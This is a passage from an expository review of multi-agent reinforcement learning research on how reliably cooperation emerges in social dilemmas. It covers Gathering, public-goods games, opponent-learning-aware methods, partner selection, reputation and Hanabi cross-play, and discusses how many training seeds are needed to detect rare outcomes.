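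In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured defection by how often an agent fired while both players were present. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when an agent's rate of firing changed later, it nearly always rose.

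In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so it is 0 for wolves that always hunt together and 1 for wolves that always hunt alone. A bigger bonus for joint captures and a wider radius both led to more cooperation. Some wolves cooperated by finding each other before hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

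To check that these worlds were social dilemmas, the researchers paired agents that had learned peaceful policies with agents that had learned aggressive ones. They used the average scores as values for T, R, P and S, the four payoffs of a two-move game. They call a world a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the usual conditions, which include at least one of two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator scores higher than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear means that defecting against a defector scores higher than being exploited (P > S). Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering, and some of those in Wolfpack, were prisoner's dilemmas, which have both motives.

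### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give later rewards more weight, defected more in both games. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it makes retaliation a stronger deterrent. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it is worth more to a patient agent. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

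The agents learned from a stored batch of recent experience. Enlarging this batch from 100,000 to a million steps reduced defection in both games. The researchers suggest that in Gathering, more experience of the other agent helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps an attacker aim. In the other game, they suggest, it helps the wolves coordinate.

Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to track a moving target to attack. In Wolfpack, an agent can ignore its partner when hunting alone, and joint hunting is the harder skill. A larger network made it easier to learn whichever behaviour was more complex. Nobody could have predicted this from the payoffs alone, because both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. So greater ability does not push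 agents towards cooperation or defection in general.

The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. Leibo and colleagues plot average rates of defection without stating how many training runs the averages cover. A higher average could mean that agents became somewhat more aggressive in every run, or that they became very aggressive in a larger share of runs.

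### Agents that share their rewards

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports results with a measure of spread for nine worlds. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Coins, an agent gets a point for any coin it picks up, but taking one of the other agent's colour harms that agent.

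The researchers varied how much of its reward each agent passed on to the others. At a ratio of 0.5, a point earned by another agent counts half as much to an agent as a point of its own. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation:

| World | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
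| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |

In the last two worlds, agents that received only their own rewards did badly, with almost no variation. Failure to cooperate is convergent there, at least for this learning algorithm. Cooperation was much less uniform. In Clean Up at a ratio of 0.75, the standard deviation was nearly a third of the mean. Agents in Clean Up also did worse with fully shared rewards than at a ratio of 0.5, probably because an agent that receives everyone's reward cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and can do well without cleaning.

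Guo and colleagues also mixed cooperators (trained on shared rewards) with defectors (trained on their own rewards) in different proportions. In open Commons Harvest, a single defector severely reduced the others' returns, and the motive for defecting was mainly fear. In Clean Up, the motive was greed. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and once enough did, another agent could do better by only eating.

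Cooperative behaviour does not always bring high returns. Agents rewarded for altruism sometimes left apples for others, but nobody picked them. Their mean return in open Commons Harvest was 255, compared with 420 for agents with shared rewards. Such restraint would still score highly on a measure based on the apples left unpicked.

### A threshold in the return on contributions

In a public-goods game, players choose whether to contribute to a common pool, which grows and is divided equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 40,000 agents on a grid. Each agent played in five overlapping groups of five neighbouring agents. A contributor put 1 into each group's pool, which was multiplied by *r* and split five ways.

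A contributor gets back *r*/5 of its own contribution. If *r* is 4, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.8, so it would do better to keep its money. But if all five contribute 1, each receives 4. The game is therefore a social dilemma when *r* is between 1 and 5. When *r* is above 5, contributing benefits the contributor whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma.

Yang and colleagues trained agents with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, in 50 independent runs for each value of *r* from 3 to 6. All agents were defecting at the end of every run with *r* below 5, and all were cooperating at the end of every run with *r* above 5. The agents could see how many of their neighbours had contributed, so in principle they could have learned to reciprocate, but they never sustained cooperation when it required a sacrifice.

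The researchers then added a reward of 0.75 for each cooperator in an agent's own group, counting the agent itself. With this reward, the agents in every run cooperated at *r* = 4.4 and above and defected at 4.3 and below. The size of the reward explains most of this shift. Contributing to five groups lowers an agent's payoff by 5 − *r*, after counting its own share of the returns. The new reward gives the agent 0.75 for cooperating, so contributing increases its total reward once *r* exceeds 4.25. The agents cooperated in a game that was still a dilemma under the original payoffs but hardly one under the rewards they trained on.

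Starting conditions made no difference in the cases Yang and colleagues show. With the added reward, populations that began as all defectors, as a random mixture or as two separate halves all ended in defection at *r* = 4.1 and in cooperation at 4.7. The learning rule mattered more. When agents tended to copy more successful neighbours, some cooperation survived once *r* reached 3.7, because cooperators formed clusters that protected the ones inside. With tabular Q-learning, cooperators and defectors coexisted, and cooperation stayed below 60 per cent even at *r* = 6. The sharp threshold at 5 is therefore highly repeatable across seeds but specific to the learning method.

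### Scarcity, exploration and group size

Scarce food made agents in Gathering aggressive, but scarcity can also lead agents to cooperate. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world with a nutritious crop that weeds outcompete and a less valuable wild plant that needs no care. Agents can water the crop, spread its seeds and clear the weeds. Any agent can harvest the crop, so others benefit from the farmers' work.

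Four agents learned to farm only if wild food was scarce and their discount factor was high. The same two conditions made agents in Gathering attack each other. Scarcity and patience seem to favour investing in later rewards, which can mean planting a crop or removing a rival, depending on the world.

Hamon and colleagues also made wild food scarcer during training until the agents took up farming, then made it plentiful again. These agents kept farming, whereas agents trained only with plentiful wild food remained foragers. Two populations in the same environment can thus behave differently because of their past, which is Beatty's causal dependence.

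Farming failed in groups of more than about five agents, which Hamon and colleagues attribute to cheaters that ate the crop without tending it. The limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one episode to the next. When successful agents could copy themselves and unsuccessful ones died, farming spread and the limit disappeared, at least up to the simulation's maximum of 32 agents. This rule added natural selection to individual learning but treated farmers and cheaters the same.

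Larger groups also cooperated less in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which tested agents that pass on reputations by gossip. In a game where a player can pay 0.3 to give another player 0.5, ten agents cooperated 73 per cent of the time, 30 agents 40 per cent and 60 agents 34 per cent. The paper suggests this is because gossip takes longer to reach everyone in a larger network. All three groups trained for 30,000 steps, so the larger ones may also have needed more time to learn.

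Exploration can increase or reduce cooperation. In the public-goods game, making the agents' choices more random produced some cooperation below the threshold and slowed the move to full cooperation above it. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that more exploration destroyed cooperation among 900 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. The collapse was worst when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The two results are compatible, since randomness can disrupt existing cooperation but can only add cooperation to a population that has none.

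All 900 agents used the same neural network. When Weng and Lee instead divided them at random into ten groups, each with its own network, cooperation held up better. They conclude that it was hard for a single network to distinguish cooperative from uncooperative situations while learning from every agent's random moves. When all 900 agents share a network, a run contains only one learner, so 900 cooperators count as one observation of what training produces. The same is true of the 40,000 agents in the public-goods game, who also shared one policy.

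### Five runs of one method

Plots of individual runs show variation that is hidden in averages. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, plotted five runs of a method for making agents cooperate in the Coin Game, a version of Coins. Two agents, red and blue, move on a three-by-three grid. An agent gets one point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents pick up every coin, half the coins they take are the other agent's colour, so their combined reward averages 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 per coin.

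Baumann added a third agent, a planner, that could give each player a bonus or penalty of up to one point after seeing its actions. The planner learned by predicting how these bonuses and penalties would change the players' next update. It reliably led players to cooperate in simple two-move games. In the Coin Game, the five runs of 250,000 episodes each differed only in their random seed but ended with very different degrees of cooperation. Some did only slightly better than players that pick up every coin, and none reached full cooperation.

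In one run, one player's reward ended well below zero while the other's was much higher. The players' combined reward would hide this, because a moderately positive total can come from two players partly cooperating or from one exploiting the other. Baumann was unsure of the cause but suggested that the planner may have rewarded or punished players for picking up coins of any colour.

In *SocialJax*, by contrast, returns in Coins hardly varied between runs at ratios of 0.5 and above, so the consistency of a game's results can depend heavily on the training method. The two implementations differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that *SocialJax* fixed the transfers in advance, while Baumann's planner had to learn them as the players were learning.

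### Averages that hide a split

Suppose two methods are each run ten times. With the first, agents cooperate between 55 and 65 per cent of the time in every run. With the second, they cooperate 97 per cent of the time in six runs and 5 per cent in the other four. Both methods average about 60 per cent. The second has a standard error of about 15 points, and a reader who sees "60 ± 15" would probably picture agents that cooperate somewhat more often than not, although none of its runs produced such agents.

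A published standard deviation can sometimes reveal the split. For a rate between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the standard deviation is at most about √(*m*(1 − *m*)), a limit reached only if every run ends at 0 or 1. In the example, the limit is 0.49 and the observed value is about 0.45, so the runs must have ended close to 0 or 1. In the MAPPO runs at exactly *r* = 5, by contrast, an average of 42.5 per cent of agents cooperated, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, where a complete split would have given 49. Most of those runs therefore ended with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. This makes sense because at *r* = 5 contributing neither raises nor lowers an agent's own payoff.

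Hartigan's dip test can check for two peaks if the results of individual runs are available. It takes the curve showing the share of runs at or below each value and finds the closest curve that a distribution with one peak could produce. The dip is the largest gap between the two curves. A small p-value means a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if there were only one peak.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, used the test to investigate a discrepancy between two sets of runs. Their benchmark has 20 environments in which agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. They first trained 16 algorithms with seven seeds. In one environment, based on a business platform, four algorithms had returns 59 to 93 per cent lower in a ten-seed extension than in the original study. The pooled results seemed to form two clusters, one around 3,000 and the other between 42,000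 and 117,000. The first seven seeds had apparently come mostly from the high cluster.

They tested three of the algorithms with 16 results each, and separately tested a suspicious group of 30 runs from another environment:

| Results tested | Number | Dip | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 16 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
| MADDPG | 16 | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG | 16 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| Suspicious group from another environment | 30 | 0.055 | 0.88 |

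Pant and Yu accepted two peaks for only the first two algorithms, and withdrew the idea that the group of 30 runs had two. They describe M3DDPG as having a single broad peak, but the test does not establish this. The p-value of 0.349 means that the 16 results did not establish a second peak, but there may still be one.

Even the two clear cases do not show that the seed determines whether agents cooperate. Pant and Yu got 16 results by combining runs in which agents received only their own payoffs with runs in which they also received a share of the others', so the difference in rewards may explain some of the split. They also tested returns rather than cooperation, so agents in the low cluster might have exploited each other or learned badly.

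The test is also poor at finding rare outcomes. If agents cooperate in nine runs and defect in one, that one run does not form a separate peak, however far it lies from the others. Finding such exceptions takes more runs.

### How many runs are needed

If one run in five turns out differently from the rest, the chance that five runs include no exception is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. For ten runs it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

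A researcher usually has the opposite problem, which is to infer the failure rate from runs that all succeeded. By the formula in the first section, ten successes in ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. The table applies both calculations to numbers of runs used in these studies:

| Runs | Chance of missing a one-in-five outcome | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
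|---|---|---|
| 5 (Baumann) | 33% | 45% |
| 7 (Pant and Yu's first study) | 21% | 35% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 50 (Yang and colleagues) | under 0.01% | 6% |

It takes 59 successful runs in a row to show that failures occur in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, and 299 to show that they occur in fewer than 1 per cent. A single exception is also weak evidence of how common exceptions are. One lopsided run among Baumann's five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent.

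*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies a simulated world of 640 agents that learn where to move, with ten training seeds per condition. The researchers averaged all the tests from each seed before comparing conditions, so each seed counts once. The agents' roles as cooperators or defectors are fixed, so the study does not test whether cooperation emerges, but it does show that a uniform result can depend on the training schedule. The population formed bands that travelled around the world in all ten seeds when cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, but in none when both learned at the same rate. The conditions that produced the bands changed with further training, so these results apply only to the length of training that the researchers chose.

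Until recently, slow training was a good reason to use few seeds. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins took about 150 hours with a widely used toolkit and under three hours with their own software, which runs thousands of copies of the world in parallel on a graphics processor. At those speeds, 59 runs one after another would take about a year with the older toolkit and about a week with theirs.

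Researchers testing whether a change in training makes agents more cooperative can also learn more from each run by using the same seeds with and without the change. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, did this in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learned to set taxes either with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, national income in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and that the basic income makes a smaller difference within that regime.

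Comparing the two versions seed by seed removes the large differences between regimes. When the government's goal combined income and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. With pairing, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent would have widened the interval to between a reduction of 0.097 and an increase of 0.018. It would have taken about 20 times as many independent runs to get the narrower interval. But pairing does not help estimate how often each regime arises, because 22 pairs contain only 22 seeds.

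## Agents trained with varied, chosen or anticipated partners

Most agents in the experiments so far trained with whichever partners the experimenters gave them, and treated those partners as part of the environment. Agents can also train with varied partners, choose their partners, or take into account that a partner is learning too. Any of these changes can turn defection into cooperation without altering the payoffs. In the most informative recent experiment, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*) got cooperation by training agents with a mix of partners, using learning methods that normally lead to defection. Their explanation builds on earlier work with agents that anticipate how their partners will learn.

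### Anticipating the partner's learning

An ordinary policy-gradient learner tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected reward given its own policy weights θ¹ and its partner's weights θ². It treats θ² as fixed, even though the partner is about to change it. Jakob Foerster and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a method known as LOLA. A LOLA agent tries to raise

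V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the step that the partner will take to raise its own reward. The direction of that step depends on how the first agent plays, so the agent can choose a policy that leads its partner to learn something useful.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Each cooperative move lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *a* after its partner cooperates and never cooperates after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, the partner's average payoff is (2*a* − 1)*q* and the agent's is (2 − *a*)*q*.

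With *q* fixed, the agent does better by lowering *a*, but the partner will learn to cooperate more only if *a* is above one half. If *a* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, an ordinary learner lowers *a*. A LOLA agent that expects its partner to change *q* by 0.1 × (2*a* − 1) raises *a*, because the gain from the partner's additional cooperation exceeds the loss from raising *a*. If the LOLA agent expects a step only a tenth as large, it lowers *a*. The size of the expected step, called the look-ahead rate, can therefore determine whether anticipation helps.

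In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents that store their policies in tables learn a version of tit for tat, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). But when both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to influence the other's learning without having to adapt to the other's influence. This mistake may explain why LOLA can push agents away from outcomes where ordinary learners would stay. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

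### How often anticipation succeeds

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, counted how many of 100 seeds led to cooperation with a later method of this kind. It looks several updates ahead and has one term for the agent's own future learning and another for its partner's. They tested each term separately, using the same seeds:

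| What the learner anticipates | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary policy gradient) | 27% | 8% |
| Its own learning | 27% | 8% |
| Its partner's learning | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

Anticipating the partner made cooperation at least four times as common in the prisoner's dilemma, but most runs still failed to reach it. In the stag hunt, the researchers compared the methods from 441 starting points. Anticipation succeeded from 72 points where learning without it had failed, and it never failed where learning without it had succeeded. These 72 points lay close to the boundary between the basins of attraction of cooperation and defection. Anticipation therefore enlarges the cooperative basin, but the outcome still depends on where learning starts.

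LOLA was unreliable in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). That study used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each agent sees a single noisy measure of how much the two agents' policies differ. Cooperation can be an equilibrium here if agents cooperate only with similar agents. The researchers tried 128 combinations of LOLA settings with five seeds each. A few runs clearly succeeded, but the settings that produced one of these successes failed on the other four seeds.

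Six combinations produced at least partial cooperation in three or more of their five runs. The researchers ran each another 20 times, and only 41 of the 120 new runs ended with both players doing better than mutual defection. In 19 of those 41, the players had not stayed above that level throughout the final 5,000 steps. The drop from at least 60 per cent to 34 per cent is expected after picking the best of many noisy results, because a combination that succeeds in a third of runs will succeed in at least three out of five about 21 per cent of the time.

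In the same game, initially training agents with two kinds of partner led to cooperation more reliably than using an elaborate learning rule. The researchers first trained each agent to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated policies, which taught it to cooperate with the copies and defect against the rest. When pairs of these agents then trained against each other with an ordinary learning rule, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. Without the initial training, the agents generally ended in mutual defection, and none of 26 runs reached a cooperative outcome.

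### A mixture of partners without labels

Weis and colleagues wanted agents to influence each other's learning without any built-in assumption about how a partner learns. Their agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the example above. Each agent is a small recurrent network that takes in the whole game so far before every move, so it can change its behaviour during a game even though its weights stay fixed until afterwards. Researchers call this in-context learning.

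An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to infer this from the partner's moves.

The agents converged on cooperation with both learning methods tested, in experiments with ten seeds. One was A2C, a standard actor–critic method. The other trains a network to predict how a game will continue, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the agent towards the moves that do better in these simulations.

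Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only with another learner. In the other, they trained with the same mixture of learners and fixed strategies as before, but at the start of each game they received either the five numbers that defined the partner's fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was a learner.

The control with labels shows that varied partners alone are not enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows what kind of partner it has can develop separate policies for fixed strategies and for learners. When it plays with learners, it is then in much the same position as an agent trained only with learners. Agents cooperated only when they had to use a single policy to adapt to every partner.

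Ten seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. For A2C, the researchers also searched over learning settings in each experiment and reported the best, so results that agree across seeds might still differ under other settings.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

The proposed mechanism comes from a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues on agents that learn at different speeds. Weis and colleagues tested the mechanism's steps one at a time.

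The first agent, trained only with fixed strategies, learned to identify its partner's strategy from the opening moves and switch to the best reply within the same game.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner takes a larger share of the gains from cooperation but makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner. In the invented example, an agent with *a* = 0.8 is an extortioner. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.6 per round while the extortioner gets 1.2, and if the partner cooperates half as often, both get half as much. A partner that looks for its best reply will therefore end up cooperating every time for half of what the extortioner gets. An agent is vulnerable to extortion because it adapts, since a partner that always defected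 would leave the extortioner with nothing.

The extortioner trained with A2C earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The extortioner trained by prediction earned about 0.9, which was still more than its partner earned. Weis and colleagues suggest that the A2C agent had found a complicated way to exploit its particular opponent, because its play was irregular.

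Next, they trained two extortioners against each other. If both kept to *a* = 0.8, each would return only four fifths of the other's cooperation, so cooperation would die out and both would end up with 0. Either could get 0.6 by always cooperating instead, so both are under pressure to give in. In the experiment, each agent drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

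Training on the full mixture combines these steps. The fixed strategies force agents to keep adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Mutual extortion then moves them towards cooperation. Early in training, games between learners did begin with attempts at extortion, and cooperation increased as the games went on.

The evidence is weakest for the step from mutual extortion to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues trained pairs of A2C extortioners with five random seeds, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. A2C agents kept cooperating in the full mixture, possibly because playing regularly against fixed strategies preserved their ability to adapt.

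The same training leads these agents to cooperate with each other and to exploit partners that cannot retaliate, so they do not have a general disposition to cooperate. They mostly defect once they recognise a fixed strategy that doesn't reciprocate. The best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in every round, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and half of the training rewards agents for finding such replies. Under these conditions, both cooperation between learners and exploitation of unconditional cooperators may well be convergent.

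### Choosing partners

When agents can choose their partners, cooperating can also help an agent get chosen. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, showed each agent in a population every other agent's last move and let it pick a partner for one round of a prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent could not refuse. The agents learned whom to pick and how to play through Q-learning with neural networks, and their only reward was the game's payoffs.

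Over 14 runs, agents with random partners learned to defect and never recovered. Agents that chose their partners mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes, but they went through several phases on the way:

- At first they picked partners badly and learned to defect.
- From about episode 2,500, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploited them.
- From about episode 5,000, more agents retaliated against exploiters, and exploitation declined steeply.
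- By episode 15,000, most agents played tit for tat.

If training had stopped at episode 4,000, partner choice would have appeared to produce exploiters. When the exploration rate was too low, the agents failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. When it was high, they passed through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

Retaliating against a defector also made an agent less likely to be picked as a partner, because others saw that its last move was a defection. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most because they avoided this penalty while others punished defectors.

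Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when such selection favours cooperation. Each of their agents has a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner does, so none of them can reciprocate. A fixed rule decides whether two partners stay together for the next round:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
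| Stay only if both cooperated | Cooperation can grow |
| Stay only if both defected | Cooperation can grow |
| Always stay | Defection |
| Always switch | Defection |

A two-round game shows why keeping defectors together helps. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, and the probability of cooperating varies across the population with mean μ and variance σ². If only cooperating pairs stay together, an agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated. Such partners are more cooperative than average, which raises the probability that the agent's second-round partner cooperates to μ + σ².

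If only defecting pairs stay together, an agent that cooperates gets a new partner, while one that defects may be stuck with another defector and can expect only μ − σ². Under both rules, cooperating in the first round brings an expected improvement in the partner of σ², worth *b*σ². The direct cost of cooperating over the two rounds is 2*c*, so on average learning moves agents towards cooperation if

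*b*σ² > 2*c*.

If all agents are alike, the variance σ² is 0 and a new partner is no better or worse than the old one, so selection has no effect. The variance is largest, at 1/4, when half of the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. Even then, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost, although the required ratio is lower in longer games.

Learning can itself create the variation needed for a group of cooperators to form. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that all started with a 50 per cent probability of cooperating. Raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators, because larger and noisier updates made the agents' probabilities diverge. In another set of 30 simulations, *b* was 3 and *c* was 0.1, so the condition required a variance of 0.067. The populations started with a variance of 0.05 but still developed a group of cooperators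 alongside a group of defectors, presumably for the same reason. Chance events early in training can therefore lead one agent to cooperate and another to defect, even when they share a starting policy, learning rule and population.

Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, report that random matching led to much higher average rewards than fixed pairs when agents played a whole repeated game with each partner and learned by policy gradient. They suspect that earlier studies of random matching found defection because they used Q-learning, single rounds or too little training. In their account, random matching helps because agents meet partners with forgiving strategies, who continue to cooperate after a defection, so selfish learners can return to mutual cooperation.

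Such strategies first have to exist in the population, and a common way of generating random strategies produces few extreme ones. Merrill and McAvoy sampled 100,000 strategies with probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that the sample missed important parts of the range of possible behaviour. Sampling that favoured probabilities near 0 and 1 covered the range much better. Weis and colleagues also drew their fixed strategies uniformly, so their agents trained mostly with erratic partners. Only about one draw in 100,000 would have all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit for tat. A mixture with more reciprocators or unconditional cooperators might lead to a different result.

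### The starting reputation

Reputation can inform agents about partners they have never met. The gossip experiment in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* gave each agent a reputation between −1 and 1, but nothing in the program made a high number good. The agents had to learn both how to change reputations and how to respond to them. The default starting value was 0, and the researchers also tried others with ten agents:

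| Starting reputation | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 73% |
| −1 for everyone | 56% |
| Random | 48% |
| +1 for everyone | 38% |

These figures are averages over six seeds. Starting every reputation at +1, which a designer might well choose as a generous default, causes about half as much cooperation as starting at 0. The researchers conjecture that reputations that start at the maximum can only fall, which leaves too little contrast between good and bad partners.

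The agents sometimes learned to use reputation in strange ways. In a population where everyone could gossip with everyone else, an agent lowered a partner's reputation by about 1 after cooperating with that partner and raised it by about 1 after defecting. It cooperated with partners above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Two agents whose reputations start at 0 therefore cooperate, which lowers both reputations to about −1. They then defect, which returns both to about 0, and the cycle repeats. Someone who watched only one round could mistake them for steady cooperators or defectors.

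Cooperation also depended on honest gossip, and fell from 73 to 47 per cent when agents could pass on false reputations. LOLA and a later method, Advantage Alignment, did worse than the reputation learners in this game, perhaps because they used the reputations poorly.

### Beyond two moves

Cooperation is easy to discover in games with two moves, because an agent that moves at random cooperates about half the time. In richer environments, cooperation is a skill that random behaviour hardly ever produces. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, cooperating required a complicated pattern of outputs, which the researchers think is partly why untrained networks never found cooperation. They also warn that learning to tell copies from random policies may not prepare an agent to recognise trained opponents that defect.

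A mixture of partners like that of Weis and colleagues would face the same difficulty. Five random numbers are enough to define a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, and the resulting partners range from generous to hostile, but agents with random weights in Gathering or Commons Harvest would mostly wander. A developer would probably have to train partners first to get a useful range, and the choice of partners would then be part of the history on which the result depends.

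The few tests in richer games are discouraging so far. Learned reputations improved cooperation only moderately when ten agents played Coins. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested anticipation with larger neural networks and 25 seeds per method, and all the agents in their repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, agents that anticipated only their partner's learning had the highest average score, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But that average came almost entirely from one seed that scored 117. The other 24 averaged about 0.1, and the median was zero for every method.

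Weis and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could work in large language models, which also adapt in context and train on many kinds of behaviour. Their evidence comes from networks with 128 hidden units that play a game with two moves. Language models often learn from their instructions who their partner is, and in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, that kind of information was enough to bring back defection.

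## Hanabi agents paired with partners from other training runs

In a social dilemma, an agent can do badly with a new partner because one of them is selfish or because they misunderstand each other. Both seemed to happen when researchers paired pricing algorithms from different training runs. The card game Hanabi rules out selfishness, because the players share one score and nobody can gain at a partner's expense. Any agent that learns to play it well is a cooperator, but agents from different runs may still cooperate in different ways.

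### Hints with a second meaning

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI because players have to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the piles, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's cards but not their own.

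On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. If it loses all three, the game ends and most researchers count the score as zero.

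It usually takes two hints to identify a card completely, and the team rarely has enough hints for that, so good players give hints a second meaning by convention. Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and the blue pile is empty. A player holds the red 3, which should be played now, and the only blue 5, which should be kept. The rest of the hand contains no red or blue cards and no 3s or 5s. Under an invented "rank convention", a rank hint means "play this card" and a colour hint means "keep it", while a "colour convention" reverses these meanings.

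| Hint giver | Hint receiver | Red 3 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Rank | Hint "3", played | Hint "blue", kept |
| Colour | Colour | Hint "red", played | Hint "5", kept |
| Rank | Colour | Hint "3", kept | Hint "blue", played and lost |
| Colour | Rank | Hint "red", kept | Hint "5", played and lost |

Either convention works if both players use it. If they use different ones, the receiver keeps the card that fits and plays the one that doesn't. The players then lose a life and can no longer complete the blue pile, and three such mistakes bring the score to zero.

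### Twelve agents that could not play together

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents by self-play with SAD, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own runs, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from different runs play together. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

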